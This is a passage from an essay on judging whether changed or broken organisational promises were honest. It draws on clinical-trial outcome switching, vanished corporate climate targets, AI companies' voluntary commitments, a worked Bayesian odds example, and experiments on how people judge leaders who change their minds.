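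DeepMind published the most, although it had promised nothing. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its chips and never said how many it delivered. This pattern may not hold generally, because all seven cases became known through an announcement, a leak or a quarrel, which excludes any change that nobody noticed. To find out how common such changes are, someone has to start from a complete list of promises and check every one.

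### Outcomes that vanish from clinical trials

Medical researchers have the best lists of stated plans. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers are supposed to list the outcomes by which they will judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year, in a public register. The main ones are called primary outcomes and the rest secondary outcomes.

Registration matters because a researcher who can choose outcomes after seeing the results can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose a trial of such a drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of appearing to show an effect by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researchers report only that outcome, readers will think the drug works.

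Medicine's rule allows changes if researchers disclose them. Under CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials that 585 journals endorse, authors should report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". The duty applies from the start of the trial, well before anyone has seen the results. A team that discovers a better way to measure pain may switch to it, but must tell readers about the switch and explain why.

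Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether leading journals enforce this. They compared the reports of all 67 trials that five of these journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the outcomes the researchers had specified before each trial began. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers had disclosed the change.

Of the 67 trials, 58 broke the rule. The published reports omitted 19 of the 97 primary outcomes and 367 of the 818 secondary ones. The authors also added 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new, more than five per trial, and declared only 13.7% of their additions. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* repeats an earlier count of 354 outcomes dropped and 357 silently added.

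Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and that the original outcomes can turn out to be poor. That is true, but nobody had objected to replacing poor outcomes, which the rule allows if researchers disclose the change. The *New England Journal* said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. Goldacre's team had found that this took between one and seven hours per trial.

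In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies of 20 teams whose trials they had criticised. Some asked for trust, saying they had not meant to manipulate their findings. One said its report had explained that the missing outcomes would appear in a later publication, but the report contained no such explanation. Another gave a better defence, saying it had fixed its outcomes before anyone on the team knew which patients had received which treatment. If so, it could not have chosen them to make the drug look better. That is a good answer to a charge of cheating, but it does not address the charge of leaving readers uninformed.

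COMPare cannot show how many of these researchers meant to mislead, and its letters deliberately left out motives. A 2015 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that switching favoured statistically significant results in about half of the trials where someone had checked. Carelessness would sometimes have that effect too, so the figure is only suggestive. COMPare does establish that silent changes were normal. Few people believe that 87% of the trial teams in the world's best medical journals are frauds, so a silent change in a field where they are this common is only weak evidence of deception.

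### Climate targets and promises to the White House

Companies' climate targets are more like the promises of AI companies. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 firms that had set targets to cut emissions by 2020.

| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
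| Never disclosed the outcome | 320 | 30.7% |

The researchers say the 320 "disappeared" targets probably belonged either to firms that quietly removed a target they expected to miss or to firms that replaced theirs with a more ambitious one for a later year. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline, whose financial statements for 2020 did not mention its target for that year. The airline had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Reporting whether it had met the 2020 target would have helped readers judge whether it was raising its ambitions or moving the deadline.

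Some firms had published enough data for Jiang and colleagues to work out whether they met their vanished targets. Among those whose target was for a fixed total of emissions, 63.2% would have missed it. If the same share holds for all 320 firms that kept quiet, about 202 missed their targets and 118 met them. Adding the firms that reported their results gives 290 misses, of which 70% went unreported, and 751 successes, of which 16% went unreported. On these estimates, firms were about 4.4 times as likely to keep quiet after a miss as after a success.

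A firm's silence about a measurable target is decent evidence that it missed the target. It is much weaker evidence that the firm never meant to try, because a firm that tried hard and fell short has the same reason to keep quiet.

Firms had little to fear from admitting a missed target or from staying silent about it. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that openly missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss. News media covered three of the misses, all by firms that had admitted them. On average, the researchers found no significant effect of the misses on share prices or environmental ratings. Yet announcing the targets had improved both the firms' ratings and the tone of their press coverage. A firm could benefit from making a promise and lose almost nothing by failing to keep it, which would tempt even a fairly honest firm to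 promise too much.

For AI companies, the nearest equivalent is a study of the voluntary commitments that 16 of them made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

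A company that scored zero may still have acted, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish such information, and a company with good security has some reason not to describe it. A few of the companies largely did not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores therefore measure openness better than performance, and they provide little evidence of intent.

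A high score does not show that an organisation kept any particular promise either. OpenAI scored highest on a set of commitments that did not include the pledge it made to its Superalignment team in the same month.

### Putting several clues together

None of these studies provides the figure an observer would most like to have, the share of broken promises that were insincere from the start. He has to estimate that and then adjust the estimate for the evidence in front of him. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, does this most simply in terms of odds:

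**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The odds here are of honesty against deception, so 3 to 1 means a 75% chance that the change was honest. A likelihood ratio above 1 favours honesty, and one below 1 favours deception. With several independent clues, one multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn.

Suppose a company sells schools a program that marks essays. In January it promises that a teacher will check every mark until the program agrees with experienced teachers on 95% of 1,000 test essays. In September it stops the checks, which saves it a lot of money, and publishes full test results showing 96% agreement. But it does not tell the schools that the checks have stopped, and a parent finds out in November from a reworded help page.

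If the change was honest, the company meant its promise and ended the checks because the program had passed. If it was deceptive, the company always planned to drop the teachers once the schools had signed, and picked easy essays to give itself an excuse. The observer thinks about three in four such changes are honest. All the percentages below are invented.

| Clue | Probability if honest | Probability if deceptive | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Chance of honesty |
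|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any clues | | | | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| It published the results | 60% | 20% | 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The change saved it money | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| It met a precise condition set in advance | 50% | 10% | 5 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| It did not tell the schools | 30% | 75% | 0.4 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

The saving tells us very little, because honest companies like to save money too. The condition is the strongest evidence, and it favours honesty, because a company planning a pretext would usually prefer a vague promise that it could claim to have met whatever happened. Keeping the change from the schools counts against the company, but not decisively, since honest companies also dislike sending awkward letters.

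### Counting one clue twice

The 92% figure is too high because two of the clues overlap. A company that has announced a numerical condition will nearly always publish the results that meet it, whatever its motives, since otherwise nobody would believe it had met the condition. Publication therefore adds little evidence once the observer has counted the condition.

He can correct for this by asking how likely the company was to publish, given that it had set a condition and met it. If the probability is 90% for an honest company and 75% for a deceptive one, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.2. The final odds of honesty are then 3 × 1.2 × 0.67 × 5 × 0.4, or about 4.8 to 1. That makes the chance of honesty 83% and raises the chance of deception from 8% to 17%.

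Critics make this mistake as easily as admirers do. Suppose the saving from ending the checks also raised the company's share price and earned its chief executive a bonus. A critic might count the saving, the share price and the bonus as three separate reasons for suspicion. If he gives each a ratio of 0.67, counting the last two lowers the odds of honesty from 4.8 to 2.1, and the chance from 83% to 68%, although they add no new evidence.

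Witnesses can overlap in the same way. The half-dozen people who told Kahn that the Superalignment team was short of chips all knew the same team's work and had probably heard the same complaints. Together, their accounts deserve more weight than one person's account but less than six independent ones.

### Changing the numbers

Since the percentages are guesses, the observer should see what happens when he alters them.

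| Assumption | Odds of honesty | Chance of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| As corrected above | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| Only one such change in four is honest | 0.53 to 1 | 35% |
| Companies in this trade rarely announce changes (ratio for silence 0.8) | 9.6 to 1 | 91% |
| The company had promised to tell schools of any change (ratio for silence 0.1) | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| The condition was only that the program be "accurate enough" (ratio 1.2) | 2.9 to 1 | 74% |

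In the last row, the ratio for publication returns to its original value of 3, because a company with a vague condition could more easily have withheld its results.

The starting odds matter most. Someone who trusts most companies and someone who distrusts most of them can agree about every clue and still reach opposite verdicts. Much of the quarrel over Anthropic's scaling policy is probably less about what happened in February 2026 than about how much to trust an AI company to begin with. The calculation cannot settle how much trust is warranted, but it can help the two sides see that this is what they disagree about.

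The silence ratio depends on how often changes normally go unannounced and on what the company had said it would do. Undeclared changes were so common among the medical researchers COMPare checked that the ratio for them should be close to 1, which makes their silence weak evidence of deception. Silence is much stronger evidence against a company that had promised to announce changes.

Even if every probability is right, the method compares only the explanations that someone thought to include. Carelessness is often a strong third candidate, as it was for OpenAI's 20% pledge. An observer can add it by giving it a share of the starting probability and estimating how likely each clue would be if carelessness were the cause. How sure the observer needs to be depends on the decision. An 83% chance of honesty may be enough for a school to renew its contract, but it would be a poor basis for calling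 the company honest in court, or for calling it a fraud. A high figure also does not excuse the company's silence, because it should have told the schools in any case.

### How people judge a change of mind

People rarely calculate like this, and psychologists have studied what they do instead. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, ran 15 studies of leaders who changed their position. Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes one with nearly 800 participants. Each read that a member of the US Congress had taken a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage, for either moral reasons ("it's a matter of justice") or practical ones such as cost. Participants rated the politician before and after learning that he or she had switched sides and given a new reason.

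Participants thought politicians who changed position were more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support if they had first taken a moral stance than if they had started with practical reasons. Even participants who agreed with the new position thought so, though less strongly.

The effect was modest. Fritz reports in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* that the difference in perceived hypocrisy was statistically significant in 11 of the 15 studies, while the difference in effectiveness was significant in only five. The results were similar for business leaders. When participants heard that a leader had changed after a transforming experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, they thought the leader more courageous but were still critical of the hypocrisy.

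New information can matter a great deal when the subject is less moral. In a 2012 experiment by the political scientists Levendusky and Horowitz, a fictional president threatened to use force abroad and then backed down. When he cited new information, 39% of people approved, compared with 33% for a president who had stayed out from the start. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that going back on his word did not lower the president's approval. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues extended the experiment in 2014 with 2,226 Americans recruited online, all of whom read that one country had invaded another.

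| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | not tested |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Breaking a threat to fight lowered the president's approval by 22 points, and breaking a promise to stay out lowered it by 12. When the president had new information, breaking the threat raised approval by 14 points, and breaking the promise carried no penalty. However, survey respondents were told as fact that the president had received this information and that military experts agreed with the decision. An outsider judging a company has only the company's word for what it learned. A later replication, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, also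 suggests that the penalty for inconsistency may be smaller than these figures or may depend on the circumstances.

An explanation easily loses its effect when someone challenges it. In *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?*, Robison (2021) ran three experiments in which a politician did something unpopular, such as voting to cut school spending in his own district. Giving a reason often improved people's opinion of him. The improvement disappeared when someone else suggested a selfish motive, even if the accuser was a political rival people found not very credible.

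Observers also judge changes less harshly when the changes suit them. *Candidate repositioning, valence, and backfire* (Gooch, 2022) summarises earlier studies in which voters did not punish politicians for moving towards the voters' own view, and judged recent changes more harshly than old ones. But partisanship does not always determine how people react. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition, Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for backing down from a threat. Both also accepted the justification that backing down was in America's interest.

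These experiments measured approval, not how accurately participants judged intentions. Most of the politicians were fictional and had no real intentions to misjudge, so the results cannot show that participants were wrong. Fritz also objects that the studies left out clues people normally use to tell a real change of mind from a convenient one, such as how the person behaves over time. A participant who reads two short statements can judge only from the contradiction between them.

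Still, the results suggest when observers of AI companies should distrust their first reactions. They are likely to be too hard on a company that spoke in moral terms, as AI companies do when they discuss safety, and too easy on one that spoke only of costs. They may accept "we learned something new" without asking what the company learned or when. But they may reject the same explanation at a hint of greed, although a profit motive had a likelihood ratio of only 0.67 in the essay-marking case. One remedy is to imagine a similar change that goes against their own preferences. For example, observers who think Anthropic's revision clause allowed it to drop the pause could ask whether they would have been as relaxed if it had used the clause to drop something they valued.

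### Making a later change easier to judge

An organisation can make later changes to its plans easier to judge. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, advises them to explain their plans publicly but keep these separate from binding commitments. Where companies are unsure how dangerous a technology will be, they can commit to a response that depends on particular warning signs. If a measure would be useless unless everyone took it, they can commit to it on condition that their rivals do the same, and explain what assurance of this they would accept.

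Wang and colleagues want companies to specify what evidence would show that they had kept a commitment. They also suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done, including whether they did anything they would not have done anyway. If OpenAI had followed this advice in July 2023, it would have had to publish a figure for the Superalignment team's chips by January 2024, while the team still existed.

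Trial registers add a public record that the author cannot quietly rewrite. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of each entry, so Goldacre's team could recover what researchers had planned before they started. A company could do the same by leaving each superseded promise online beside its replacement, with the date, the reason and the people who might have relied on it. COMPare shows that disclosing a change can take little effort. Goldacre's team added two outcomes at the end of that project, and its paper reported both additions with a reason for each.

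But a register does little good if nobody reads it. The trials in COMPare had registers, guidelines and journals listed as CONSORT endorsers, and most of them still broke the rule. Mandatory disclosure does not guarantee candour either. Jiang and colleagues found that climate targets disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosures, possibly because firms there were under more pressure and found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Somebody outside the organisation has to compare the old promise with the result and be able to publish what they find.

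Organisations can also bind themselves too tightly. A trial team that could never replace a faulty measure, for example, would produce worse medicine. A company that makes an absolute promise before it understands the problem may later have to choose between keeping a bad rule and breaking its word. It may also distort its judgment to avoid that choice, which is the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

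The public makes this worse by rewarding absolute promises. In five studies with 3,080 participants, *When Hypocrisy Is Rewarded* found that people thought better of someone who said lying is never okay and then lied than of someone who said lying is sometimes okay and then lied. But Kellogg Insight's *Surprising Role of Surprise in Hypocrisy* reports that the more certain people sound, the more hypocritical they seem when they later contradict themselves. A company that wants to look good this year will therefore promise too much, and its later leaders will take the blame when the plans change.

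The climate study slightly supports Karnofsky's fear that harsh criticism will stop companies from admitting mistakes. FedEx and Kraft Heinz were two of the three firms the press covered for missing their climate targets, and both had admitted it themselves. Their shares did about 4% and 6% worse than expected around the time of the articles, but two firms are far too few to prove that the articles caused this.

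The best compromise is to promise the effort outright and the result only on condition of a test, as the laboratory with method A could do. The essay-marking company made the teachers' checks depend on a test, but it could have removed the suspicion that it picked easy essays by letting an examination board choose them. It could also have promised unconditionally to write to every school 30 days before the checks ended, and to refund any school that wanted to leave.
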